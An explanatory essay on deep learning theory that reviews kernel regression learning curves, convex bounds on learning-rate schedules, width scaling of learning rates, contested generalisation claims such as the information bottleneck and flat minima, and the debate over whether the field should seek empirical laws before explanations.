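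Now suppose the strengths differ, with five components at 9 and the other five at 1/9. Then κ is still 1, but the learnabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and E₀ rises to 5.6. If all the target's power is in the strong components, the error is 0.06. If it is all in the weak ones, the error is 4.5, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero, because the predictor fits signal from the weak components with the strong ones.

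Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits, using the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network. Learning to tell 0s from 1s took fewer examples than learning to tell 8s from 9s, and the predicted errors for both tasks agreed closely with the measured ones. The strengths of the components were very similar in the two tasks, but the 0-versus-1 target had more of its power in the strongest components. The formula also matched the results for a different kernel on digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The derivation strictly requires infinitely many examples, but the formula described average errors well even with a few.

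Simon, Dickens and colleagues also found that the formula agreed well with real networks of finite width, including networks 500 units wide and, in one experiment, networks only 20 units wide. But Canatar and colleagues found that with enough training examples, even their two-layer networks with 50,000 hidden units departed from the formula, because the effects of finite width became important.

Both teams first had to measure the components, their strengths and the target's powers from the images, because the formula requires a very detailed description of the data to predict a test error.

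### Gaussian features that are not Gaussian

The derivation treats the value of each component on each example as an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. This can't be right, because all the components are computed from the same input. Suppose the input is a single Gaussian number x, and two of the components are x and (x² − 1)/√2. They are uncorrelated, but if x is 2, the second component has to be about 2.12. The second component also can't fall below about −0.71, while a Gaussian variable can take any value.

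Part of the derivation holds without the Gaussian assumption. Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that when there is no ridge penalty, the learnabilities of all the components add up to exactly n, the number of training examples. With ten components and five examples, the total is always five, whatever the kernel. They use the Gaussian assumption to calculate how the components divide this total and how much predictions vary between training sets. Even for that, they say, they need only a symmetric distribution and certain sums that stay close to their averages.

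A case with no Gaussian features shows why the sums matter. It has ten equally likely inputs and a kernel that treats any two different inputs as completely dissimilar, so the ten components again have equal strengths. If the training set contains five different inputs, the predictor learns the right answers for those and predicts zero for the rest. On average, half the target's power remains, which is exactly what the formula gives.

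But if each example is an independent draw, some inputs may come up more than once. Each input then has a 0.9⁵ = 59% chance of being absent from the training set, so the average error is 0.59 instead of 0.5. Making the problem larger does not help, since with 5,000 draws from 10,000 inputs the average error is about 0.61. There is one component for each input here, and each example has a nonzero value only on its own component, so there is little to average. A photograph presumably has sizeable values on many components at once, so the errors in the assumption may cancel.

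Mathematicians have long known of similar cases. Many properties of large random matrices depend only on the means and variances of their entries, just as the average of many dice rolls follows a bell curve although a single roll does not. Simon, Dickens and colleagues cited this precedent but said no satisfying explanation had yet emerged for real data.

Theorists have since replaced part of the assumption with proofs. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) credits several groups with showing, under specific conditions, that the quantities in the error concentrate around the values the formula uses. One of these works, *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024), sets out to bound the discrepancy explicitly for finite numbers of examples. The proofs apply only when the data meet the conditions, and *Learning between the peaks* has to prove that they hold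 in its own case. There is now good evidence that details average out in kernel regression, but for real photographs that evidence still comes mainly from experiments.

### From raw images to learning curves

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, removed much of the need to measure the components. They studied kernels that are unaffected by rotating the data, a class that includes the kernels of standard fully connected networks. They propose that the components are approximately certain polynomials in the data. If the data have variance γ₁ in one direction, γ₂ in the next, and so on, the strength of a polynomial is

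strength = c × γ₁^a × γ₂^b × ...

where a and b are the powers to which the leading term raises each direction, and c depends only on the kernel and the total degree.

For example, let γ₁ be 0.1, γ₂ be 0.005, and c be 1 for every degree. The polynomial for x₁ then has strength 0.1, the one for x₁² has 0.01, and the one for x₂ has 0.005. Kernel regression should therefore learn a curved relationship in the first direction before a straight one in the second. We can calculate this order from the variances without computing the similarity of any pair of images.

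Karkada and colleagues proved their proposal for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, then applied it to real images and put the results into the error formula. This assumes that both the data and the components in the error formula are Gaussian, which cannot be exactly true. If the data are Gaussian, their squares are not, so the components cannot all be Gaussian.

The combination still predicted the learning curves, which show how test error falls as the number of examples grows, for several kernels on CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, it also predicted the number of examples needed to reach a given error, including the constant factor as well as the exponent. For tasks with real labels, Karkada and colleagues had to remove overlaps between the polynomials before measuring the target's power in each. The polynomials overlap slightly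 when the data are not quite Gaussian, so treating them as uncorrelated would count some of that power more than once.

The proposal broke down when the kernel was too narrow compared with the spread of the data, and some kernels also needed data that varied in many directions. The agreement got worse as the data became simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to handwritten digits to tables. This surprising order makes sense if details average out, because a photograph mixes far more influences than a row of a table does.

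Selective reporting is a poor explanation for these successes. Several groups derived the error formula by different methods, and it has worked for many combinations of kernel and data. Karkada and colleagues also reported their failures, and the proposed explanation accounts for the order of those failures.

Averaging cannot explain a result from Karkada and colleagues. They trained ordinary three-layer networks under conditions in which the networks learn features, so kernel regression no longer describes them. The networks still learned the polynomials in the predicted order. The time to learn each polynomial scaled as one over the square root of its strength, so a polynomial 100 times weaker took about ten times as long. Kernel regression and these networks may both be biased toward the same simple functions, but the theory of kernel regression does not explain why.

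The error formula does not apply to all feature-learning networks. Simon and colleagues note in their 2026 survey of the field that theories that assume fixed features often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

### Learning-rate schedules and convex losses

The common cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along half of a cosine wave. A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, keeps the rate constant for most of training and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown. The loss falls slowly while the rate is constant and drops suddenly when the cooldown begins.

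Convex optimisation theory describes losses shaped like a bowl. If a loss is convex, a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The losses of neural networks do not have this property. For example, a toy network's loss (2ab − 6)² is zero when a and b are both √3 and when both are −√3. Halfway between these points, where a and b are both zero, the loss is 36, but the line joining them is at zero.

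Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, nevertheless compared language models with a bound from convex theory, which they take from earlier work by Defazio and colleagues. Let γ be the base learning rate and ηₜ the schedule, so that the learning rate at step t is γηₜ. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and G a limit on the size of the gradient. Write Sₖ for the sum of ηₜ from step k to the last step, T, and Qₖ for the sum of ηₜ² over the same steps. The expected loss at the end, minus the loss at the solution, is at most

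D²/(2γS₁) + (γG²/2) × [Q₁/S₁ + Σ ηₖQₖ/(SₖSₖ₊₁)]

where the last sum runs from k = 1 to T − 1. The first term is large if the steps are too small to cover the distance to the solution. The second is large if the steps are so big that the weights keep jumping around it. The best γ balances the two.

With the best γ, the bound is a multiple of DG/√T. For 10,000 steps, the multiple is 3.28 with a constant learning rate, 2.16 with a cooldown over the last 20% of training, and 2.00 if the rate falls linearly from the start. The advantage of a cooldown increases with longer training. For a million steps, the multiple rises to 3.92 with a constant rate but hardly changes for the other two schedules.

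A one-weight example shows what the cooldown does. Suppose the loss is the absolute value of the weight, so its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight at 0.03 moves to −0.07, then back to 0.03, and keeps alternating between the two. Its average loss stays at 0.05 until the learning rate falls.

### How well the bound matches

Schaipp and colleagues compared the bound with the test loss of a language model with 210 million parameters. The two curves had very similar shapes, including the sudden drop during cooldown. In both theory and practice, the cosine schedule and the schedule with a cooldown ended at about the same loss, but the cosine schedule needed roughly twice the base learning rate of the other. Because nobody knows D and G for a real network, Schaipp and colleagues set both to 1, so they could compare only the shapes of the curves and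 not the actual loss values.

They then used the bound to choose learning rates. If a developer tunes the rate for 50,000 steps and then decides to train for longer, the old rate is too high, because the best base rate falls as 1/√T. According to the bound, the developer should continue at 0.525 times the old rate if the run doubles in length, and at 0.375 times if it becomes four times as long. Schaipp and colleagues tried this on models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. The final loss was about 0.01 lower than with the old rate, an improvement that would otherwise have taken 6% to 7% more training. After the change, though, the loss fell more slowly than the bound suggested.

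The bound also implies that the best learning rate for a straight-line decay should be about e^0.7, or 2.0, times the best rate for a 20% cooldown. Tuning a 124-million-parameter model under both schedules gave almost exactly this ratio. The straight-line decay finished with a loss of 2.954, compared with 2.966 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

These predictions matter because the resemblance between the curves could partly result from selection. Convex theory has many bounds. Schaipp and colleagues tried a more common type, which limits the lowest loss reached at any point instead of the loss at the last step, and it did not resemble the training curves. If researchers could choose among 20 bounds, and each independently had a 5% chance of resembling the curves by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match would be 64%. But a bound that matched by accident would be unlikely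 to also give the right ratio between learning rates.

Experiments by Schaipp and colleagues provide some evidence that the theory and real training share a property, which is that gradients do not shrink towards zero during training. The drop during cooldown is clear in the bound only under this condition. The same drop appears when gradient descent minimises a simple convex function of two variables with sharp creases, where the gradients also stay large. Schaipp and colleagues suggest that lasting gradients are the key to the drop, and that in real networks they could come from creases in the loss or from the noise of small batches. One could test this by finding networks whose gradients do vanish and checking whether the drop disappears.

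The shape of the loss along the weights' path may also matter more than its shape as a whole. Convexity implies that moving from the current weights to the solution never lowers the loss by more than the current slope predicts. The proof needs this kind of inequality only between points that training visits, and between those points and the solution, so it still holds if the loss is not convex elsewhere.

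In the toy network, suppose both weights start at 0.5 and grow together to √3. Extrapolating from the slope at the start gives a fall in loss of 27.1, but the actual fall is 30.25, so the inequality fails. When both weights have reached 1, the same calculation gives 23.4 and the actual remaining fall is 16, so the inequality holds. It holds towards the solution along most of this path, even though the loss is not convex. Researchers could measure how often it holds in a language model.

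Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why convex theory matches real training, though they cite work suggesting that network losses may be reasonably close to convex. They also mention a competing account of the cooldown, in which training follows a river at the bottom of a steep valley. This resembles the central flow's path along a valley. The convex and river accounts might be compatible, since a valley can be bowl-shaped across its width without the whole landscape being convex.

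Another gap is that the bound applies to stochastic gradient descent, while most of the language-model experiments used a version of Adam. Schaipp and colleagues found similar behaviour in an image task with stochastic gradient descent, so the match does not depend on Adam. But the bound cannot explain why one optimiser works better than another.

### Learning rates for wider networks

A schedule still needs a base learning rate, and finding one for a large network by trial and error takes a lot of compute. Maximal update parameterisation is a set of rules for scaling a network's starting weights and learning rates with its width. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used it for "zero-shot hyperparameter transfer", in which a developer tunes the learning rate on a narrow network, adjusts it by the rules, and uses it on a wide network without tuning again.

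The rules follow from deciding what should stay the same as the width grows. A simple example is a network with one input, x = 1, and n hidden units. Unit i has the value wᵢ, and the output is the sum of aᵢwᵢ. Each wᵢ starts at 1 or −1, and the loss falls by 1 for each unit the output rises. One step with learning rate η adds ηaᵢ to each wᵢ, which raises the output by η times the sum of aᵢ².

In the usual parameterisation, the output weights aᵢ start at about 1/√n in size. In maximal update parameterisation, they start at about 1/n, and the learning rate for the hidden weights is proportional to n.

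| | Usual, n = 100 | Usual, n = 10,000 | Maximal update, n = 100 | Maximal update, n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of each output weight | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate for hidden weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Change in each hidden unit | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Resulting change in output | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both methods keep the change in the output at 0.1, but with the usual one, each hidden unit changes less as the network gets wider, and the output changes only because many tiny changes add up. At infinite width, the units don't change at all, so the network learns no features. With maximal update parameterisation, each unit changes by the same amount at any width. A narrow network then learns in much the same way as a wide one, so a learning rate chosen on the narrow network is more likely to suit the wide one.

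The learning rate for the output weights also needs adjusting. One step changes aᵢ by ηwᵢ, so the output changes by nη. With a learning rate of 0.001, the output changes by 0.1 at width 100 but by 10 at width 10,000. Dividing the rate by 100 for the wider network brings the change back to 0.1. Without this adjustment, a rate that worked on the narrow network could make the wide one diverge.

In real networks, these rules are only the starting point of a theory about infinite width. Theorists call a network "lazy" if its units barely change during training and "rich" if they change substantially. Simon and colleagues show that this distinction is also visible at ordinary widths. They trained a network of 200 units to imitate one with three units. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small factor, its weights grew and gathered around the directions used by the three-unit network.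 With a large factor, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

### How wide is wide enough?

The existence of an infinite-width limit does not explain why learning rates transfer well between networks of practical size. Suppose the best learning rate at width n is e^(b/n) times the best rate at infinite width, for some constant b. If b is 10, the best rate for a network of width 100 is only 11% above the limit. If b is 500, it is 148 times the limit. The best rate approaches the same limit in both cases, so a developer cannot tell which case applies from a proof that the limit exists.

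Near the best learning rate, a small error in the logarithm of the rate raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the error. That error is b/n, so doubling the width n of the narrow network halves it and cuts the extra loss to a quarter. If the other effects of finite width on the loss shrink only as 1/n, the best learning rate becomes reliable well before the loss gets close to its limit. This would help to explain successful transfer, but only if b is small enough, which the infinite-width argument does not guarantee.

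Averaging therefore explains part of the success of maximal update parameterisation. The limit exists because, in a wide network, the units' collective behaviour matters more than random variation in any one unit. Averaging does not explain how quickly real networks approach that limit. Perhaps a few features control the best learning rate, and narrow networks already learn those features well. Researchers could test this by finding which features differ between widths and checking whether they affect the best rate.

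Selective reporting is harder to rule out for learning-rate transfer than for kernel regression. Developers have a result to publish when a learning rate copied from a small network works on a large one, but when it fails they may retune the large network without reporting the failure. A fair estimate of how well transfer works would have to count every attempt, with the widths, optimisers and network designs chosen in advance.

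Depth raises a further problem because the infinite-depth limit is not always unique. Many deep networks add each layer's output to a running total, which would grow without bound as depth increased unless each layer's contribution shrank. Theorists can multiply each contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth. With 1/depth, the total changes smoothly from layer to layer, while with 1/√depth it changes more like a random walk. Simon and colleagues report that the two choices lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and that it is not yet clear which limit is more important to study.

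## Which proposed laws of generalisation failed when tested?

Later tests showed that three well-known claims about generalisation, all supported by the first measurements, held in far fewer cases than people had thought. The claims were that networks generalise because they discard information about their inputs, that solutions generalise better if they lie in flat regions of the loss, and that capable models converge on one way of representing the world.

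### Compression in the information bottleneck theory

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues used it to define the information bottleneck, a summary of the input that keeps as much information as possible about the right answer and as little as possible about anything else. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) argued that deep networks learn such summaries without being explicitly trained to.

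Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main evidence came from a small network with 12 binary inputs and a yes-or-no answer. Each hidden unit used the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. They trained 50 copies from different starting weights and estimated how much each layer's values revealed about the input and about the answer. The layers revealed more about the answer over the first few hundred passes through the training data, then less about the input over the next several thousand. They attributed this compression to the random noise of small batches, and believed that it largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting.

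Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* said the idea might also explain how human brains learn. But the 2017 paper had already reported that when the networks trained on only 5% of the possible inputs, compression also removed information about the answer. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby blamed the resulting overfitting largely on compression.

Measuring the mutual information between a layer and the input was also a problem. A layer's values are a fixed function of the input, so if no two inputs give exactly the same values, the input can be determined exactly from the values. The mutual information is then always 12 bits for the 4,096 equally likely inputs here. For continuous inputs it is usually infinite. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby got a more useful number by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and treating values in the same bin as equal, but the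 network itself does no such rounding.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper) showed how the bins can create compression. A simplified version of its calculation uses one hidden unit with weight w and four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The table compares tanh with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU columns use 100 bins from 0 to 10, the largest value reached.

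| Weight w | Tanh outputs | Information after binning | ReLU outputs | Information after binning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 2 bits | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 bits |
| 5 | about −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 5, 10 | 1.5 bits |

Weights tend to grow during training, so the tanh unit seems to gain information and then lose it. It seems to lose information because its four outputs, though still different at w = 5, all fall into the two end bins. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs stay apart.

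### What happened when others tested it

Saxe and colleagues reran the original experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the hidden layers showed no compression, but the network still generalised well. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different method to estimate the information.

They also tested whether compression causes generalisation. Some of their linear networks generalised well and others badly, but none compressed. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed substantially but still overfitted. So a network can have either property without the other. Compression also didn't require the noise of small batches, because tanh networks compressed just as strongly with full-batch training, which lacks that noise.

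Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied while the conference was still reviewing Saxe and colleagues' paper. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts that they accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Another group then built a new estimator and found compression in the ReLU example. By 2021, Lorenzen and colleagues listed six studies that had found compression (including the original), six that had not (including one Schwartz-Ziv co-wrote), and nine with mixed results.

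Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the dispute over estimators by training networks whose units can take at most 256 different values. Because the rounding is part of the network, they could calculate the mutual information exactly. On the original task, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. The original observation was therefore not just an artefact of binning, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it isn't general.

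The exact method also suggests that the theory explains little about networks that work well. On handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues saw compression in a network with one layer narrowed to two units, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer reached over 95% and lost almost no information.

Some of the theory survives in a weaker form. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) used bins that adapt to the range of the values, and found that compression doesn't require an activation function that levels off. The amount of compression varied greatly with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer accompanied better generalisation. Saxe and colleagues found a different kind of compression when they gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones.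 Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the input as a whole kept rising. This compression happened while the network was still fitting the data, so there was no separate second phase.

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review by Schwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, acknowledges that studies of compression have given inconsistent results. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) changes the theory and reports compression with five different activation functions. A new definition that makes the pattern appear more often, like Dumas's smaller unit for atomic weights, needs separate support, and this one would have to predict which networks generalise.

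### Flat and sharp minima

The argument that flat minima generalise better is that the training loss and the test loss differ slightly, so their minima are in slightly different places. Suppose they are 0.1 apart along one direction. If the loss is ½Sx², where S is the curvature, being 0.1 from the minimum adds 0.05 to the loss when S is 10 and 0.5 when S is 100. The loss of a network at a flat minimum should therefore rise less on new data. Saxe and colleagues note that experiments have found a correlation between flatness and generalisation in certain settings and architectures, but that a 2017 analysis by Dinh and colleagues showed that sharp minima can generalise well too.

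In the toy network that predicts abx, the sharpness can change without changing the predictions. Its loss was (2ab − 6)², so any weights with ab = 3 fit the training example perfectly, and the sharpness there is 8(a² + b²). With both weights at √3, the sharpness is 48. With a = 30 and b = 0.1, it is 7,200. Both networks predict 3x for every input, so they have the same test loss on any data. Similar rescaling works in a ReLU network of any size. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by 10 multiplies its values by 10, and dividing the weights out of it by 10 cancels the change.

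The argument for flat minima fails here because it depends on the distance between the minima of the training and test losses being fixed. If ab = 3.1 fit the test data perfectly, the nearest perfect weights would be about 0.041 from the flat solution but only 0.0033 from the sharp one. The sharp solution's shorter distance would cancel its extra curvature, and both networks would have a test loss of 0.04.

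A defender can reply that training with a learning rate of 0.01 would never find the sharp solution, because its sharpness of 7,200 is far above the stability limit of 200. This is fair, but it replaces the claim that sharpness determines how well a network generalises with a weaker one, that sharpness might be a useful guide among the solutions a particular training method reaches.

Another defence is to measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 1% raises the training loss from 0 to about 0.0145 in either network, so the two networks are equally sharp by this measure. This answers the rescaling objection but doesn't show that the new measure predicts generalisation.

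Even a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation would be hard to interpret, because at the edge of stability the learning rate sets the sharpness. A network trained with twice the learning rate will often end up about half as sharp. If it also generalises better, the flatness may be responsible, or the larger steps may have led to different features, with the flatness as a by-product. Batch size creates the same problem, since smaller batches also lead to lower sharpness. To separate these explanations, one would have to change the sharpness while keeping the learning rate and batch size fixed.

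The simple version of the claim, that flat minima generalise better, still appears in the literature. *To Compress or Not to Compress* describes flat minima as "known for their improved generalization properties", in a passage about a result linking them to mutual information.

### Do capable models see the world alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one learned from images and another from text, because all are approaching the same statistical model of reality. If so, a theorist could study what the models share and ignore much of how each one works.

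A vision model and a language model represent a cat as lists of numbers that may have different lengths, so one can't compare the lists directly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, follow the method of Huh and colleagues, which compares relations between items instead. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten images nearest to it in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The nearest-neighbour score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), use the similarities between all pairs of items. Both kinds of score rose as the language models became more capable.

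Gröger and colleagues found two reasons why the scores would rise even if the models had nothing in common, one of which is width. For n items and two sets of d random, unrelated features, CKA averages about d/(n + d) instead of zero. The comparisons covered values of d/n from 0.19 to 8, which would give chance scores from 0.16 to 0.89. Real features are not this random, so the effect on them will differ. The nearest-neighbour score's chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width.

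The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, found the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. They counted only how far the real score exceeded a threshold that shuffled data rarely pass, rescaled so that a perfect score stays at 1. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.56 if it is 0.1.

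Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Some correlation with CKA remains, but Gröger and colleagues see no systematic increase in the corrected scores with model size. They also found that models' representations become more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between items. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say that it refines the original rather than refutes it. That description is generous to the original hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues claimed more than agreement about neighbours.

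*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that CKA and the nearest-neighbour score differ in two ways at once. CKA compares all the items together and uses their actual similarities, while the nearest-neighbour score looks at small groups and uses only the identities of the neighbours. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. It connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible tree and counts the links that the two trees share. After the same correction, this score also generally rose with ability.

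This is weaker evidence of large-scale agreement than it seems, because the shortest tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. Two models that matched only on nearest neighbours could therefore score about 50%.

You and colleagues also required the lengths of shared links to match across models, and the trend flattened as they made this requirement stricter. Even their middle setting gives a link only 37% of its full weight if the two lengths differ by 1%, and almost none if they differ by 10%. Distances could therefore match closely enough to be useful and still fail the stricter tests.

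Neither version shows that models converge on reality, because models that learned from similar data could agree and share the same mistakes. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose testing this with models of astronomical data, since astronomers already have physical measurements of galaxies to compare the representations with. Simon and colleagues count common representations among the universal phenomena they expect a theory of deep learning to explain. Such a theory would still need to explain why models agree about neighbours, but if it predicted matching distances, it would predict something nobody has reliably found.

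### Why the early evidence misled

The two toy networks with ab = 3 make the same predictions, but their sharpness differs by a factor of 150, and their mutual information also differs, though by less. To calculate mutual information in linear networks, Saxe and colleagues added noise of variance 1 to the hidden values. If x follows a standard bell curve, the hidden value ax then carries ½ log₂(1 + a²) bits about x, which is 1 bit when a is √3 and 4.9 bits when a is 30. A quantity that can change this much while every prediction stays the same can't determine generalisation by itself, and anyone proposing such a quantity can check for this by hand before training a network.

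CKA had a different fault. Its chance level depended on model size. Capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so a score that rises with capability could reflect size alone. Shuffling the captions takes little compute compared with training the models, and it would have exposed the problem at the start.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the same two phases when they repeated their measurements on a second task with a different network. But they used tanh throughout, so they did not test whether the phases depended on the activation function. For handwritten digits, they checked only that the gradients became noisy late in training, which they took to be enough for compression. Saxe and colleagues later found the same change in the gradients of networks that never compressed.

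## Should deep learning look for laws before explanations?

Replacing tanh with ReLU and shuffling captions are both simple experiments, and in December 2017 the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi publicly asked for more like them. He and Ben Recht had just won an award at NIPS, a leading conference in the field, for an older paper on kernel methods. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant the field relied on more and more tricks that worked well but that people understood poorly.

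Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, responded the next day (Synced, 2017). In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that people had built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought this order was natural, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complex ones only when they have practical importance. He compared criticising engineers because theory had not caught up to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot.

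This list contains only successes and doesn't show that theory develops by itself. LeCun's example of a failure is better evidence. He wrote that researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, even though the networks worked well in many situations, because the loss was not convex and nobody could guarantee that training would converge.

The toy network with the loss (2ab − 6)² shows that a missing guarantee can matter little. If b starts at exactly −a, very small steps take both weights to zero, where the slope vanishes and the loss stays at 36. So no guarantee of reaching a perfect solution can cover every starting point. But the weights do reach one from any other start, and random starting weights almost never satisfy b = −a exactly.

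Rahimi did not want the field to wait for theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical methods were important and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn about small building blocks instead of whole models. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) added that he and Rahimi had used "rigor" mainly to mean better experiments, not more mathematical theory.

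The addendum also gives two examples of what such experiments can do without a theorem. Rahimi had described a network that stopped training properly after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague found that the change had rounded the Adam optimiser's β₂ setting from 0.999 to 1. At step t, Adam divides by 1 − β₂ᵗ, which is zero when β₂ is 1, so the failure was an ordinary software bug. In the second example, gradient descent failed to settle at a minimum of a two-layer network. Another colleague suspected that the problem was unrealistically lopsided, with a condition number (a measure of how unevenly it responds in different directions) of 10²⁰. Recht and Rahimi reduced this to 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour, so the puzzle remained.

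VentureBeat reports that LeCun later answered the same charge again by defending deep learning as engineering and empirical science, which is close to what Recht had asked for. The organisers of ICLR's 2026 workshop *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)* made a similar request. They wrote that theorems about deep learning had so far been limited to overly simplified settings, and called for controlled experiments that could confirm or refute theories.

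### Simple claims before proofs

Jamie Simon, the first author of the 2026 paper on learning mechanics, argues more specifically for starting with measured laws. In *learning mechanics*, an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, he says that large AI companies have teams that measure how each training setting should change with the others. If they find an exponent that looks like two, within the error bars, they can use it immediately and also give it to a theorist, who will often find a good reason for it.

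Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to run experiments often and to value simple insight over technical difficulty, though they warn that conference reviewers tend to reward difficulty. They say the research they favour aims to predict average behaviour accurately more than to prove rigorous bounds on the worst case.

One of their examples is a rule about batch size that has a simple explanation. If a developer doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and takes half as many steps, stochastic gradient descent often follows nearly the same path. Suppose the gradient measured on a batch of B examples has mean g and variance s²/B. Two steps with learning rate η move a weight by 2ηg on average and add noise with variance 2η²s²/B. One step with learning rate 2η and a batch of 2B also moves it by 2ηg on average, and adds noise with variance (2η)²s²/(2B), which equals 2η²s²/B.

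This argument assumes that the gradient hardly changes between the two steps, so developers have reason to distrust the rule when the gradient changes a lot. On a loss with curvature S, two ordinary steps multiply the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηS)², and one double step multiplies it by 1 − 2ηS. If ηS is 0.1, the factors are 0.81 and 0.80. If ηS is 1.2, they are 0.04 and −1.4, so doubling the learning rate makes training diverge.

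The same reasoning gives a different rule for Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. If noise dominates, that size is about s/√B. Quadrupling the batch size then doubles the average movement per step and leaves the noise per step about the same. If the developer also doubles the learning rate, the average movement and the variance of the noise per step both quadruple, which makes up for taking a quarter as many steps. Simon and colleagues cite a 2022 paper that argued for this square-root rule. A proof would add exact conditions and limits on the error, but developers can use and test the rule without one.

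### The learning mechanics programme

Simon and colleagues want theorists to go beyond laws. They present empirical laws as one of five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging. The other four are simplified models that theorists can solve, limits such as infinite width, theories of training settings, and behaviour that different networks share. They also require the finished theory to start from the basic rules of training. Theorists may make assumptions about a network's weights or performance, but must eventually derive them from those rules.

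Sometimes the derivation comes first, as when Andrew Saxe and others solved the equations for training certain deep linear networks in 2014 and found that the networks learn the components of a task one after another. Suppose a network represents a component of strength s as the product p of two equal weights, with loss ½(s − p)². With very small training steps, p grows at the rate 2p(s − p). If one component has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both products start at 0.001, the stronger component is half learned at time 1.04. By then the weaker one has reached less than 1% of its final value, and it is not half learned until time 3.45.

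Simon and colleagues say that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. The studies they cite as evidence date from 2019 or later, so the solved model gave researchers an idea of what to look for. "Laws first" is therefore too strict a rule for the whole field.

According to the interview, the five lines began as a list of advice for young researchers, which most of the paper's 14 authors drew up during a week in a cabin. They later recast the list as evidence because each piece of advice had some clear successes behind it. Daniel Kunin, another author, acknowledges that the list leaves out other approaches to the theory. It also leaves out the solvable models and limits that produced nothing useful, so it can't show how often the advice works.

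### Has the theory been useful?

Critics of learning mechanics object that it has mostly recovered facts that experimenters already knew. They say it has contributed little in practice beyond rules for scaling hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. They add that people could also have found those rules by experiment or from toy models.

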